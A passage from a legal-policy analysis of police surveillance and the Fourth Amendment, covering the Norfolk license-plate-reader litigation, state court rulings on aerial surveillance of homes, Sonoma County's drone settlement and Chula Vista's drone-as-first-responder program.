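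The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes. Soyfer and Frommer argue that Davis confused what the Constitution protects with how much police must intrude to violate that protection. In their view, people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, and police can violate it without recording every movement. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit had contrasted short-term tracking with "prolonged tracking that can reveal intimate details through habits and patterns." The court found that a search had occurred even though the planes recorded nothing at night or indoors.

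The drivers ask the court to replace Davis's standard with one that considers what the data can reveal, how cheap collecting it is compared with human surveillance, and whether it lets police look into the past. The last two factors weigh against Norfolk's system, because police would need an enormous staff to write down 1.4 million plates a day, and the records cover people whom nobody suspected.

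The drivers are probably right that Davis's standard is too strict, because the cell-tower records in *Carpenter* would have trouble meeting it too, but that does not mean they should win. Baltimore's planes took a picture every second, so an hour of good weather gave an analyst up to 3,600 positions for one person, with little left to guess. An officer using Norfolk's cameras would have to guess where a driver was for most of the day. A court could apply the drivers' test and still find that three sightings a day reveal too little.

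On April 20, several groups filed briefs supporting the drivers. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) focuses on what the technology can do. The privacy group EPIC (2026) emphasizes that police can identify people by combining plate records with other data. Norfolk officers could easily do this because they can already look up a suspect's address or check street video, and the police are installing 65 video cameras in roughly the same areas as the plate readers. The ACLU and EFF object to how cities pool their records, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). The regional network recorded Arrington's car more than twice as often as Norfolk's cameras did, which supports their objection.

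Soyfer and Frommer also argue that in the 18th century any purposeful investigation was a "search," and that recording every driver without suspicion is unreasonable for the same reason that general warrants were. Under this approach, judges would not have to decide how many sightings are too many, but an officer walking down a street looking for a stolen car would be conducting a search. That search would presumably be reasonable, so courts would have to separate ordinary police work from abuse when deciding whether a search was reasonable, rather than whether one occurred. The Fourth Circuit cannot abandon *Katz* on its own, so this argument may be meant for the Supreme Court.

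### Oklahoma, Alabama and the reading of Chatrie

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* about ten weeks after those briefs. Robert Frommer, one of the drivers' lawyers, told Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, that its reasoning fits plate readers "to a T." On this reading, the deciding factor is that police can pick anyone out of a database of past locations. Norfolk's defenders can answer that Google's record was nearly continuous and that plate readers, as Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* argues, cannot continuously follow a person.

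Two federal trial judges have since reached opposite conclusions. In May 2026, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, checked Flock's national network for Melisa Kyle's car, which had a California plate. He found more than 50 sightings in several states over a month, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found methamphetamine. On October 1, Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She accepted that plate-reader data is less detailed than phone records, but noted that phones also move through public places. She objected to police indiscriminately recording where people go over a long period and then using the record for any purpose they like.

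Fifty sightings in a month is about 1.7 a day, half the rate for Schmidt's car. If Davis was right that Norfolk's cameras recorded too little, Hill's ruling is hard to defend based on the number of sightings. She was evidently more concerned with how long the record was, and that the deputy had no good reason to consult it.

In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow her. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked him to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis relied on the rule from *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in trips on public roads. He described each record as a "snapshot" and stressed that the system collects nothing until a driver passes a camera. Hill had warned that plate readers could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city." Lewis answered that a court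 "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

Neither ruling binds other judges, and most earlier decisions agree with Lewis, though some judges had reservations. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese allowed plate-reader evidence but called the question "close and difficult" in his *Opinion and Order*. He thought police might need a warrant if the technology developed further. The Seventh Circuit, which decided *Tuggle*, also has a challenge to plate readers in Illinois before it. In the *Appellants' Reply Brief*, the drivers' lawyer, Stephens (2026), argues that collecting and storing the data is itself a search.

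The Norfolk appeal was still pending in October. It was apparently still pending in late November, when the news digest *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (Crow's Nest, 2026) linked to new local reporting on it. The Fourth Circuit's decision will likely be the most important appellate ruling yet on how far the Baltimore decision extends.

### When a small program becomes a large one

Davis's approach amounts to a density test. Whether police have conducted a search depends on how much of a person's movements their system records. Applied to drones, this test could allow a small program and forbid a large one that uses the same aircraft, software and rules. If each flight films 1% of a city's streets, ten flights a day would film an average street once every ten days, while 350 would film it 3.5 times a day, as often as Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's car. A resident would be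 outside for only some of those flights, but a flight that filmed them would capture a stretch of movement instead of a single photograph.

This makes some sense, because a city with one drone does not threaten privacy as Baltimore's planes did, and a rule that treated them alike would either ban useful flights or permit mass tracking. But density can rise much faster than the number of cameras. An officer needs at least two sightings on a trip to infer the route between them. If Norfolk's cameras stood at random points, Higdon-Topaz's 79% would imply that about 46% of trips pass two or more cameras, which is close to the 55% he found. The same calculation for the 20 cameras that police first planned gives about 1%. Real cameras stand at busy intersections, so 20 of them would trace more trips than that, but a ninefold increase in cameras could still take a system from tracing almost no trips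 to tracing about half of them.

Police could add drones one dock at a time. Each addition would seem minor, and no single purchase would mark the change. Judges who refuse to speculate about the future would keep approving the program as it grew, until one of them decided it had become too large. By then police might have years of recordings, and the good-faith exception could keep much of that evidence in court. The test also gives a city no reason to measure density. Schmidt and Arrington learned how often the cameras had recorded them only because they sued.

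A court would also have to decide which agencies' sightings to count. Arrington's rate was 2.4 sightings a day from Norfolk's cameras and 6.3 from the region's, so a city could stay under a limit while its officers used its neighbors' records. A program could also have a low average across a city while watching a few blocks heavily. Higdon-Topaz found that nearly every trip was traceable in many parts of Norfolk, and drones that answer emergency calls will keep returning to the neighborhoods that make the most calls.

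Hill's approach avoids some of these problems because she looked at what the deputy retrieved instead of how many cameras Flock had. A rule requiring police to get a warrant before looking up a month of someone's movements would apply equally to a city with ten flights a day and one with 350. The rule would not stop either city from recording everyone, and a judge would still have to decide whether a lookup covering one afternoon needs a warrant.

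## Drones over private homes in Michigan, Alaska and California

Officials who send aircraft over a home usually want to see what is in the yard rather than track the residents. Whether they may look into the yard at all therefore matters more than how much of a person's movements the camera records, the question that decided the Norfolk case. *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) lets police look with the naked eye from 1,000 feet, but states can give people more protection, and some have.

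The strongest rulings for residents, in Alaska and California, concerned police officers in planes. The drone cases, in Michigan and California, involved local officials enforcing building and zoning rules. None of the drone cases has left a ruling in force on whether flying a drone over a home is a search.

### Three flights over a Michigan property

Todd and Heather Maxon own a wooded property in Long Lake Township, Michigan. The township sued Todd Maxon in 2007 for storing salvaged cars there, then settled on terms that seemed to let him continue as long as he did not expand. In 2016, neighbors complained about the junk. Buildings and trees hid most of the property from the street, so the township hired a contractor, without getting a warrant, to photograph and film it with a drone. The contractor flew the drone on April 25 and May 26, 2017, and again on May 5, 2018, always below 400 feet,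 according to an appeals opinion reproduced by Rupprecht Law, a drone law firm.

The township sued again in 2018, and the Maxons asked the courts to exclude the pictures. Five rulings followed:

1. The trial judge relied on *Florida v. Riley* (1989) and held that the flights were not a search.
2. In 2021, the Michigan Court of Appeals held 2–1 that they were a search, and ordered the trial court to exclude the pictures.
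3. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court vacated that decision, which left it without legal force. It told the appeals court to decide whether the exclusionary rule applied to this kind of case at all.
4. Later that year, the appeals court assumed that the flights were unlawful but held, again 2–1, that the township could use the pictures.
5. In May 2024, the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously agreed, and declined to decide whether the flights were a search.

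*Peeping Town* (Massa 2025) describes the case as the first to test drone surveillance against the Fourth Amendment, so the 2021 reasoning is of interest even though it is no longer precedent. The majority accepted that, under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, the Maxons could not expect privacy from a person looking down from public airspace. It considered a drone different because it flies lower than a plane, costs much less, and is usually flown to look at someone in particular.

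In *Long Lake Township v. Todd Maxon* (2024), Justice Brian Zahra of the Michigan Supreme Court weighed the harm of excluding the drone pictures against the misconduct that exclusion might deter. Without the pictures, the township would have trouble proving its case, and judges would have to ignore an ongoing violation. He expected exclusion to deter little misconduct, because the case was civil and the township wanted only an order to clean up the property. The court's refusal to apply the exclusionary rule was fairly conventional, since the U.S. Supreme Court has also refused to apply it to parole hearings, civil tax cases and deportation.

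Two parts of the reasoning are less convincing. The trees that gave the Maxons a claim to privacy also made the pictures more valuable to the township, so on Zahra's view a better-hidden yard strengthens the case against excluding them. He also wrote that it was unreasonable to think exclusion would deter anyone, but the township paid for the flights to get evidence for this kind of lawsuit and would have had little reason to do so if it could not use the evidence. The Institute for Justice, which represented the Maxons, said the ruling removes officials' incentive to respect the Fourth Amendment in civil cases.

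The township did not seek fines, though it could have asked for up to $500 a day. Zahra wrote in a footnote to the decision that the analysis might be different for a government seeking fines for past violations, so a careful township with drone evidence will ask only for a cleanup order.

### A greenhouse in the Alaskan woods

In *State of Alaska v. John William McKelvey III* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court considered photographs that police took from a plane. In 2012, an informant told state troopers that John McKelvey was growing marijuana at his home north of Fairbanks. Trees hid the house and a translucent greenhouse from the ground. Two troopers flew past at about 600 feet, a quarter to a half mile away, and photographed the property with a lens that magnified it about nine times. The pictures showed buckets of unidentifiable plants in the greenhouse. The troopers used the pictures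 to get a warrant, then found marijuana, methamphetamine, a rifle and cash.

The court held that the troopers needed a warrant to take the pictures and the trial judge should have excluded the resulting evidence. It relied only on the Alaska Constitution. A lower court had thought it "unlikely" that the flight violated the Fourth Amendment.

Justice Dario Borghesan answered *Ciraolo* by examining why police may look at whatever is in public view. He reasoned that people can usually block the view from the ground with a fence, trees or blinds, so it is fair to say that those who do nothing have given up some privacy. To block the view from a plane, they would have to cover the yard and lose the use of it. Borghesan compared McKelvey's woods to the door of the telephone booth in *Katz v. United States* (1967), which did not make eavesdropping impossible but was enough to make an expectation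 of privacy reasonable. He also cited *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend an old rule mechanically to a very different kind of surveillance.

Alaska also applies the *Katz* test differently. In Borghesan's account, federal courts mostly ask factual questions, such as where the public flies and what equipment it can buy. Alaska's courts make a value judgment about whether people would keep as much privacy and freedom as a free society requires if police could use a technique without constitutional limits. The state constitution's explicit right to privacy makes judges there more willing to conclude that people would not.

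The difference matters a great deal in Alaska, where small planes are common. Under Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's test in *Riley*, McKelvey would have struggled to show that low flights were rare. Borghesan accepted that Alaskans fly more than other Americans, but he thought passengers look at the scenery and wildlife, and he saw no reason to think they study people's yards through powerful lenses.

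He rejected the state's other arguments too:

- The troopers' camera was one that anyone could buy. Borghesan replied that a rule based on what is for sale would shrink people's rights as technology improved.
- The pictures showed little detail. He measured the intrusion by what the technique could reveal, such as someone sunbathing or practicing a silly dance with their children. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court had looked mainly at what the government's pictures actually showed.
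- The flight had not disturbed anyone. He thought surveillance that people cannot notice was just as chilling.
- Satellite images of the property were online. Those show a single moment and are rarely up to date, which is presumably why the troopers went to the trouble of flying.
- Police might need to find an abducted child. They can already act without a warrant in an emergency.

Borghesan conceded that police would probably not fly over many yards, because fuel is expensive and officers are busy. But he thought drones could change that. The state objected that the case did not involve drones and that a statute already limited how police used them. He agreed but said that the statute could change and that the court should not ignore the likelihood of cheaper surveillance.

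The ruling applies only when police use an aircraft and vision-enhancing equipment to view a home's curtilage that the residents have shielded from view on the ground. It leaves open whether officers need a warrant to look from a plane with the naked eye. Justices Peter Maassen and Susan Carney would have required one if the officers were targeting the home. This gap should matter less for drones, because a drone's pilot sees the yard only through a camera, but the state could argue that a camera without zoom doesn't enhance vision.

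Other state courts have disagreed about aerial surveillance of homes. In 2017, Hawaii's supreme court required a warrant for purposeful surveillance of a home from the air, and in 2008 Vermont's ruled against police who had hovered low over a property for 15 to 30 minutes. Courts in South Dakota and Wisconsin have allowed police to photograph homes from aircraft with zoom lenses.

### California's older and broader rule

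California reached a similar result much earlier, in *People v. Cook*. The California Supreme Court decided the case on December 31, 1985, a few months before *Ciraolo*, although EFF places it six months after. The court wrongly predicted that the U.S. Supreme Court would probably find such flights unconstitutional.

The facts were close to those of *Ciraolo*. After an anonymous tip, two narcotics officers flew over Larry Cook's home in San Diego County at about 1,600 feet, saw what they took to be marijuana behind an 8-foot fence, and photographed it with a telephoto lens. Justice Joseph Grodin held that Cook could reasonably expect privacy from "purposeful police surveillance of his back yard from the air." He reasoned that people may have to put up with a plane passenger's glance without accepting that officers will study the yard for evidence of a crime. Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected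 almost the same distinction in *Ciraolo*.

*Cook* is broader than *McKelvey* because it does not depend on the lens police use. Grodin noted that officers could have got the same picture with an ordinary lens by flying lower, and he did not want judges to have to decide what distance was acceptable. Justice Malcolm Lucas objected in dissent that nobody at 1,600 feet could see private activity, so the flight had threatened only the privacy of marijuana growers. Grodin answered by citing *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required a warrant even though the government argued that a beeper inside a home revealed only the location of a can of ether, a drug ingredient.

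In the California Supreme Court's *People v. Mayoff* (1986), Grodin wrote that he found *Ciraolo* unconvincing and would continue to follow *Cook*. Only two justices joined his opinion, but Chief Justice Rose Bird, who dissented because she wanted more protection, also relied on *Cook*. The court still ruled against Allan Mayoff. Officers on a random patrol over Humboldt County had spotted marijuana about 200 feet from the nearest trailer on his land. Grodin treated the gardens as open fields, which police may inspect from the air if they fly too high to see what individual people are doing. He considered their view of the trailers incidental.

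*Cook* is of limited use in criminal cases. In June 1982, California voters approved Proposition 8, which largely stopped the state's courts from excluding evidence that police obtained in violation of the state constitution but not the federal one. It did not apply in *Cook* or *Mayoff* because the flights took place before it passed. If police repeated the *Cook* flight today, they would violate the state constitution but could probably use what they saw as evidence. Grodin suggested in *Mayoff* that civil suits might now be the best protection, and residents eventually used one to limit Sonoma County's drones.

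### Sonoma County's code inspectors

Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, began using drones in 2019 to find illegal cannabis farms. The inspectors worked for Permit Sonoma, the county's planning and building agency, not for the sheriff. By June 2025 they had flown drones over private property more than 700 times without a warrant, according to a lawsuit by the ACLU of Northern California. The lawsuit put the number of images at more than 5,600, according to Kim.

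The program had also expanded beyond cannabis, with nearly half of the flights in 2024 concerning other matters, such as unpermitted building and junk, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California*. The county at first required a complaint before each flight but later allowed "discretionary proactive investigations." The plaintiffs linked the drones to more than $3 million in fines between October 2020 and 2024.

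Three residents sued in state court on June 4, 2025, in *Schmitz v. Permit Sonoma*. Nichola Schmitz, who is deaf, learned that a drone was over her farm in October 2023 only because a worker pointed it out. Suzanne Brock alleged that the county had photographed an outdoor bathtub and shower that she and her daughter used, and Benjamin Verdusco alleged that it had photographed his backyard. They sued under the California Constitution and asked for a declaration and a court order (ACLU of Northern California, *Schmitz v Sonoma Complaint*).

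The county paused its flights during negotiations, according to High Times' *Sonoma County Drone Surveillance* (2026), and the ACLU announced a settlement on September 2, 2026. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Sonoma County, Curbing Invasive Runaway Drone Surveillance Program* (2026) and SecurityInfoWatch describe its main terms:

| Subject | What the county agreed to |
|---|---|
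| Warrants | Inspectors generally need an inspection warrant before they use a drone to watch or record a home or its curtilage, except in an emergency |
| Consent | An owner, tenant or other resident can agree to a flight without a warrant |
| Open fields | Inspectors may film them without a warrant or consent, but must blur homes and yards before releasing the images to the public |
| Notice | The county must tell owners or residents when a drone has recorded, or may have recorded, their property |
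| Retention | The county must delete images within 30 days, or 30 days after an investigation that uses them closes, unless the law requires it to keep them |
| Sharing | The county may not give images of homes or yards to outsiders unless the law requires it |
| Criminal cases | Inspectors who expect drone images to support a criminal case must get a warrant based on probable cause |
| Oversight | The county must give the ACLU its flight logs for two years and put a new drone policy through a public process |

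These terms are more detailed than anything in *Cook*, which has no rules on notice or deletion. An inspection warrant is usually easier to get than a criminal search warrant, so the separate term on criminal cases stops police from using inspectors to avoid the stricter standard. The notice term may be the most useful, because most residents have no other way to learn of a flight.

But the Sonoma County settlement is a contract that covers only the county's code inspectors, so it does not bind the sheriff, other counties or any court. The county paid each plaintiff $50,000 without admitting liability, and the settlement did not end the code cases against them. *Landowners' lawsuit deal ends Humboldt County drone-and-fine marijuana code enforcement* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that Humboldt County, whose marijuana patrols *Mayoff* had upheld, also agreed to stop searching for cannabis by drone.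 That case also settled, so it produced no ruling that people elsewhere could cite.

The dispute is spreading to police drones. Privacy lawsuits are one cause of heated local hearings across California, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

### A federal suit over the same program

Keni Meyer sued over the same county's drones and lost. In spring 2020 she was outdoors and partly undressed at her home near Sebastopol when she saw a drone overhead. She confronted the operator, a code enforcement officer, who told her he was writing her up. The county flew drones over her land several more times through 2023 and never sought a warrant. It found no cannabis but cited her for building violations, including an unpermitted part of the house and a fence too close to the road. In 2022 a state judge entered a judgment against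 her for more than $375,000, and she lost her home in June 2025.

Meyer sued in federal court in December 2024, relying on the Fourth Amendment. Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed the suit on July 14, 2025, and gave her three weeks to amend it. Kim, whose account of the case is sympathetic to Meyer, describes two problems.

Meyer's complaint described the drone program in general but said too little about how it had affected her. Kim points out that the county had the flight logs and footage, and that plaintiffs can usually demand such records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. That partly explains why the complaint fell short, but Meyer had seen one flight and could presumably have described it in detail. By late 2024, however, a claim about events in 2020 may have been too late, since California's deadline for such suits is generally two years.

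The claims against individual officials might have failed even with more detail. Gilliam thought qualified immunity would probably protect the officials because no earlier decision had clearly established a right against drone flights over a home. Meyer had cited *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), on thermal imaging, and *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that bringing a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch was a search, but Gilliam considered both too general.

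The *Schmitz* plaintiffs avoided much of this. They could rely on *Cook*, which directly addressed aerial surveillance of yards, whereas Meyer faced unfavorable precedents in *Ciraolo* and *Riley*. They also asked for an injunction against future flights, and qualified immunity does not block injunctions. Schmitz knew the month of the flight over her farm, but only because someone else happened to notice it.

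### Why the question stays open

Residents cannot challenge a flight they never learn about, and even when they do learn of one, a court may decide the case without ruling on whether the flight was a search. The Michigan Supreme Court did this by holding that the evidence was admissible either way. In a suit for damages, a judge can avoid the question by finding that the right was not clearly established. The next plaintiff then has no new ruling to cite and may lose for the same reason, which Kim sees as a self-perpetuating cycle.

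The Michigan Supreme Court could have ruled on the Maxons' rights and still let the township use the pictures. The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), deciding that police had conducted a search even though the good-faith exception would probably allow the evidence to be used. Zahra explained that drone technology, people's expectations of privacy and the law on low-altitude trespass were all still changing. That is a decent reason for caution, but in the meantime local governments keep flying drones, and officials sued for damages can keep arguing that the law is unclear.

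Suing for a court order under a state constitution looks like the most promising way around these obstacles, at least in states with a precedent like *Cook*. Even then, a government that expects to lose can settle, as Sonoma County did. The settlement protects the residents, but there is still no ruling about drones that other people can rely on.

### From the yard to the street

The Alaska and California rulings would give much less protection to someone police followed in public with a drone. Both courts relied on the special privacy of the home and on the residents' efforts to hide it. Borghesan wrote that people who leave their yards open to view from the ground cannot expect privacy there from the air either, and a person on a sidewalk is also open to view. His court had also held, in *Cowles v. State* (2001), that a hidden camera above a public employee's desk was not a search, because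 members of the public could see the desk.

Some of the reasoning could still extend to streets. Under Alaska's test, courts consider how much privacy would be left if a technique had no constitutional limits, and a lawyer could easily apply that test to software that follows everyone who leaves home. Borghesan's worry about cheap surveillance applies there too. But courts also weigh how useful the technique is to police, who have a better case for watching streets than gardens.

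Suppose a California police drone follows a man half a mile from a bus stop to his house. Under *Cook*, officers need a warrant to keep watching him once he enters his fenced backyard, unless there is an emergency. *Cook* does not stop them from recording the walk, which ends at his address. Baltimore's analysts often needed little more than a recording like this to identify someone.

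## Drones sent to emergency calls

In a drone as first responder (DFR) program, a 911 call usually determines where the drone goes, whereas officials in Long Lake Township and Sonoma County chose the properties their drones would look at. Police keep a DFR drone on a rooftop or in a dock, a box that shelters and charges it, and fly it to the scene, often before any officer arrives. These flights are easier to defend than Baltimore's planes because they are short and most have a reason that an outsider can check. But a city that makes enough of these flights and keeps the video can record much of what its residents do outdoors.

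### From a 911 call to stored video

Chula Vista, a California city near San Diego, launched the first American DFR program in 2018. Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the city's flight data, and UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a reprinted newspaper report from 2026, describe how a flight works:

1. A teleoperator, who is a police officer at headquarters, listens to 911 calls live while a map shows each caller's location.
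2. The teleoperator decides whether to send a drone, and can do so before a dispatcher has assigned a patrol car. Officers can also request one.
3. The drone takes off from one of four rooftop sites and climbs to 200 to 300 feet.
4. On the way, department rules forbid the teleoperator to point the camera down until the drone is over the call.
5. At the scene, the teleoperator zooms in and streams the video to officers' phones and car computers. If the problem looks minor, the teleoperator may phone the caller and close the call without sending anyone.
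6. On the way back, the camera points at the horizon by default.
7. The department deletes the video after 30 days or keeps it for up to three years, depending on how it classifies the incident.

The camera rules do the most to protect people who live under the route, but they are department policy, and the department can change them. A camera pointed at the horizon still records roofs and yards farther ahead, though at an angle that shows less of what is behind a fence.

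A department spokesman said the drones go only to "high-priority calls," but they appear to be used more broadly. In the flight data, nearly 12% of flights went to disturbances involving a person, 6% to mental health evaluations and 5% to domestic violence calls. EFF notes that police also sent drones to complaints about loud music.

The type of call can affect whether police need a warrant to look into a yard with a drone. Under *People v. Cook* (1985), California police need a warrant for purposeful aerial surveillance of a backyard, except in an emergency. A report of a man waving a gun in a backyard would probably qualify as an emergency, but a report of a noisy party would not. A resident who calls 911 about her own yard has arguably consented to the flight, but she cannot consent for her neighbors.

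### Castañares and access to the footage

Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked Chula Vista for drone footage under the California Public Records Act. The city refused, and he sued in 2021. The trial judge let the city withhold everything because the act exempts records of police investigations.

In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court rejected that blanket exemption. The court reasoned that police also send drones to calls that involve no crime, such as a mountain lion on a residential street (McNabb, 2024, *Court Ruling on Police Drone Footage*). It sent the case back and suggested reviewing each video separately. After about four years of litigation, a court ordered the city to hand over footage and pay Castañares's legal fees, according to UAS Vision.

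The decision concerns who may see the video, so it does not settle whether recording it was a search. It still gives outsiders a way to check what police say about their flights. That check is weakest for video of suspected crimes, which police may be able to withhold even though it is the most likely to show them following someone. Outsiders must also request video before police delete it, which might be only 30 days after a harmless call. Wider access also reduces the privacy of the people in these videos, who may be in distress and may not want a stranger to have the recording.

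Since April 2021, Chula Vista has also published a map of each flight with a short explanation. Sgt. Anthony Molina told Government Technology that people usually do not notice the drone, so many residents will learn of a flight only from the map. The map shows where the drone went but not what its camera recorded.

### Faster arrivals, uncertain results

The Chula Vista Police Department has published results in *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) and in a 2026 media advisory. The percentages below were calculated by dividing the department's figures.

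| | 2020 assessment | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | About 2,500 | Just over 25,000 |
| Flights that played a role in an arrest | 322 (13%) | 4,138 (17%) |
| Flights that made a patrol response unnecessary | 589 (24%) | 4,629 (19%) |
| Average response time | 148 seconds | 97 seconds, counting only flights that arrived before officers |

The 97-second average makes the drones look faster than they are because it leaves out the flights on which officers arrived first, which are about 31% of the total and probably include many of the slowest. A more useful comparison, from Government Technology, found that drones took about 3.5 minutes to reach the most urgent calls in 2024, while patrol cars took nearly 8. For 911 calls in general, Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives four to five minutes for drones and six to nine for officers.

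The teleoperator chooses which calls get a drone, which weakens all of these comparisons. Chula Vista's pilots work from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. Monday through Thursday and from 7 a.m. to midnight on weekends, so they miss most of the night, and they can skip calls that are far from a launch site. The COPS Office, a branch of the U.S. Justice Department, adds that the city's mild weather suits drones unusually well. A drone that can leave before dispatch and isn't held up by traffic lights should still arrive sooner, and other cities report similar gains. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that a pilot program in Oceanside, California, halved response times to top-priority calls.

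The benefit of the extra minutes is much less clear. The department's best-known example is a 2019 call about a man with a gun. The teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with the object and told officers before they reached him that it was a lighter. A drone could plausibly prevent a shooting this way, but this is only one case. An arrest in which a drone "played a role" might have happened without it. The avoided patrol responses are easier to believe, although a department short of officers might have closed some of those calls by phone.

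Police in Berkeley, California, wanted a drone as first responder (DFR) program. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center reviewed the evidence for the city. Its report, *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), found evidence of faster arrival but none that drones solve or reduce crime. The center advised the city to reject the program.

Maftah also tried to measure drones' effect on solved cases in San Francisco by comparing three kinds of crime that drew many drone flights with four that drew few or none. From 2024 to 2025, clearance rates rose by an average of 10% for the first group and 67.3% for the second. Most of that difference comes from arson, whose clearance rate rose 198.9%. Without arson, the second group's average rise is 23.4%. Maftah calls the comparison descriptive, not causal, and it is weak evidence against drones because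 one crime type changes the result so much. Adam Bry, the chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, has said that crime in San Francisco fell 30% after police deployed his company's drones, according to TBPN Digest's *Skydio CEO* (2026). This is also weak evidence of the drones' effect, because other changes in the city over the same period could have contributed to the fall.

### How short flights add up

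Several small police drones flown in relay have enough battery life for the surveillance that the ACLU fears. Police Magazine has argued that batteries are too limited for this, but that is true only of a single drone.

The number of drones needed depends on flight time, time at the scene and charging time. The Los Angeles Police Department estimates that leading models fly for about 40 minutes and spend 15 to 25 minutes at the scene. Charging times vary with the dock and battery, so the table includes several. A drone that flies for 40 minutes and charges for *r* minutes can begin a new flight every 40 + *r* minutes. If it spends *t* minutes of each flight at the scene, police need at least (40 + *r*) ÷ *t* drones, rounded up, to keep one there all day.

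| Time on the ground between flights | Drones needed with 25 minutes at the scene | Drones needed with 15 minutes at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (swapping batteries) | 2 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 4 | 7 |
| 90 minutes | 6 | 9 |

Chula Vista has about seven drones built for DFR, enough for every case in the table except the last. In practice it would also need spares and night pilots, and a storm would interrupt coverage. But relaying drones is ordinary practice. In November 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the city fly two drones close together at one incident, which the Chula Vista Police Department says enabled "continuous aerial coverage." Police in neighboring National City own a drone that can stay up for 24 hours on a tether, though it cannot follow anyone.

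A relay of drones over one house for weeks would raise the same question as the pole camera cases. But a relay uses most of a fleet, so persistent surveillance may be more likely to come from ordinary calls. In 2023 Chula Vista's drones went to about 4,600 calls, or 5% of the department's total, which is nearly 13 flights a day over 52 square miles. If each flight lasted the national average of 16 minutes, the drones would have flown for a total of about three and a half hours a day.

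Bry would like an autonomous drone to go to every 911 call in the country by default, as he said in The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn't draw red lines*. If Chula Vista's drones answered every call for service, the figures would change a great deal:

- The total would be about 92,000 flights a year, or 250 a day.
- At 16 minutes each, nearly three drones would be in the air at any moment, day and night.
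- The average square mile would get almost five flights a day.
- If police recorded every flight in full and kept the video for 30 days, they would always have about 2,000 hours of it.

Baltimore's planes flew about as many hours in six months. A drone films only a few blocks at a time, so a resident would appear in far less of Chula Vista's video, but the drone's camera would show what the resident looked like.

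The real program has stayed much smaller because of its cost and the department's caution. Maintenance and personnel cost $1.5 million a year, or roughly $550 per flight at the recent pace. Flights have fallen by more than a third, from about 357 a month between March 2022 and July 2024 to 227 a month since then. Molina said the department had cut back on some types of calls because of privacy concerns, but nothing obliges the next chief to do the same.

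### Federal permission to fly out of sight

The FAA normally requires a drone's pilot to keep it in sight, which would make drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs impossible, so police departments need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's view. Chula Vista got its first in May 2019, for flights of up to three miles. A second launch site that August expanded coverage to a third of the city's area, which accounted for nearly 70% of its priority calls. Those proportions show how unevenly DFR flights are distributed across a city, even when police send drones only where people call them.

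Waivers used to be slow to get, and some departments had to post an observer on a roof to watch for other aircraft. The FAA streamlined the process in April 2025 and approved 410 waivers in the first two months, according to EFF. Many departments can now fly without a rooftop observer (DroneLife, 2025). By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers under the new process. The FAA had granted 976 in the previous seven years, so the monthly rate rose about eightfold.

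An agency with a waiver may not have started a program yet, and some of the recipients are fire departments. But new programs are opening steadily. Tucson's police and fire departments expect their drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). The sheriff of Forsyth County, North Carolina, has installed three docks that cover up to 200 square miles, according to DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026).

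In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight that would reduce the need for individual waivers. In July 2026 EFF still described a waiver as the requirement police had to meet, so the proposal had not yet replaced individual waivers in practice.

FAA waivers address collision risk and don't limit whom police may film or how long they may keep the video. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, faults the FAA for refusing to enact privacy protections as drones spread. A waiver still affects privacy, however, because under Justice Byron White's reasoning in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it helps police argue that the drone was legally allowed to fly where it did.

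Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's test in the same case depends on how often the public flies at that height, so federal policy may help defendants. *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026) criticizes the emerging rules for favoring police, government and companies over ordinary people. The Federal Communications Commission also restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025, which removed many of the cheapest models from the American market. If private drones become rarer while police drones multiply, prosecutors will have more trouble showing that residents should expect drones over their yards.

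### Narrow flights or a general patrol

Bry told The Verge in June 2026 that police drones are "extremely narrow and precise." He said a drone, unlike Flock Safety's always-on plate readers, goes where police already know of an emergency and collects information only there. He compared it to a flying body camera, whose video can also show whether officers behaved well.

Bry also relies on local politics, since city councils must approve Skydio's contracts with police and residents can object at the meetings. The company sells a dashboard that lets a department publish each drone's path, the reason for its flight and the area its camera covered. Skydio added the camera coverage after a woman worried that police had filmed her on her own property. Bry says the record showed that they had not.

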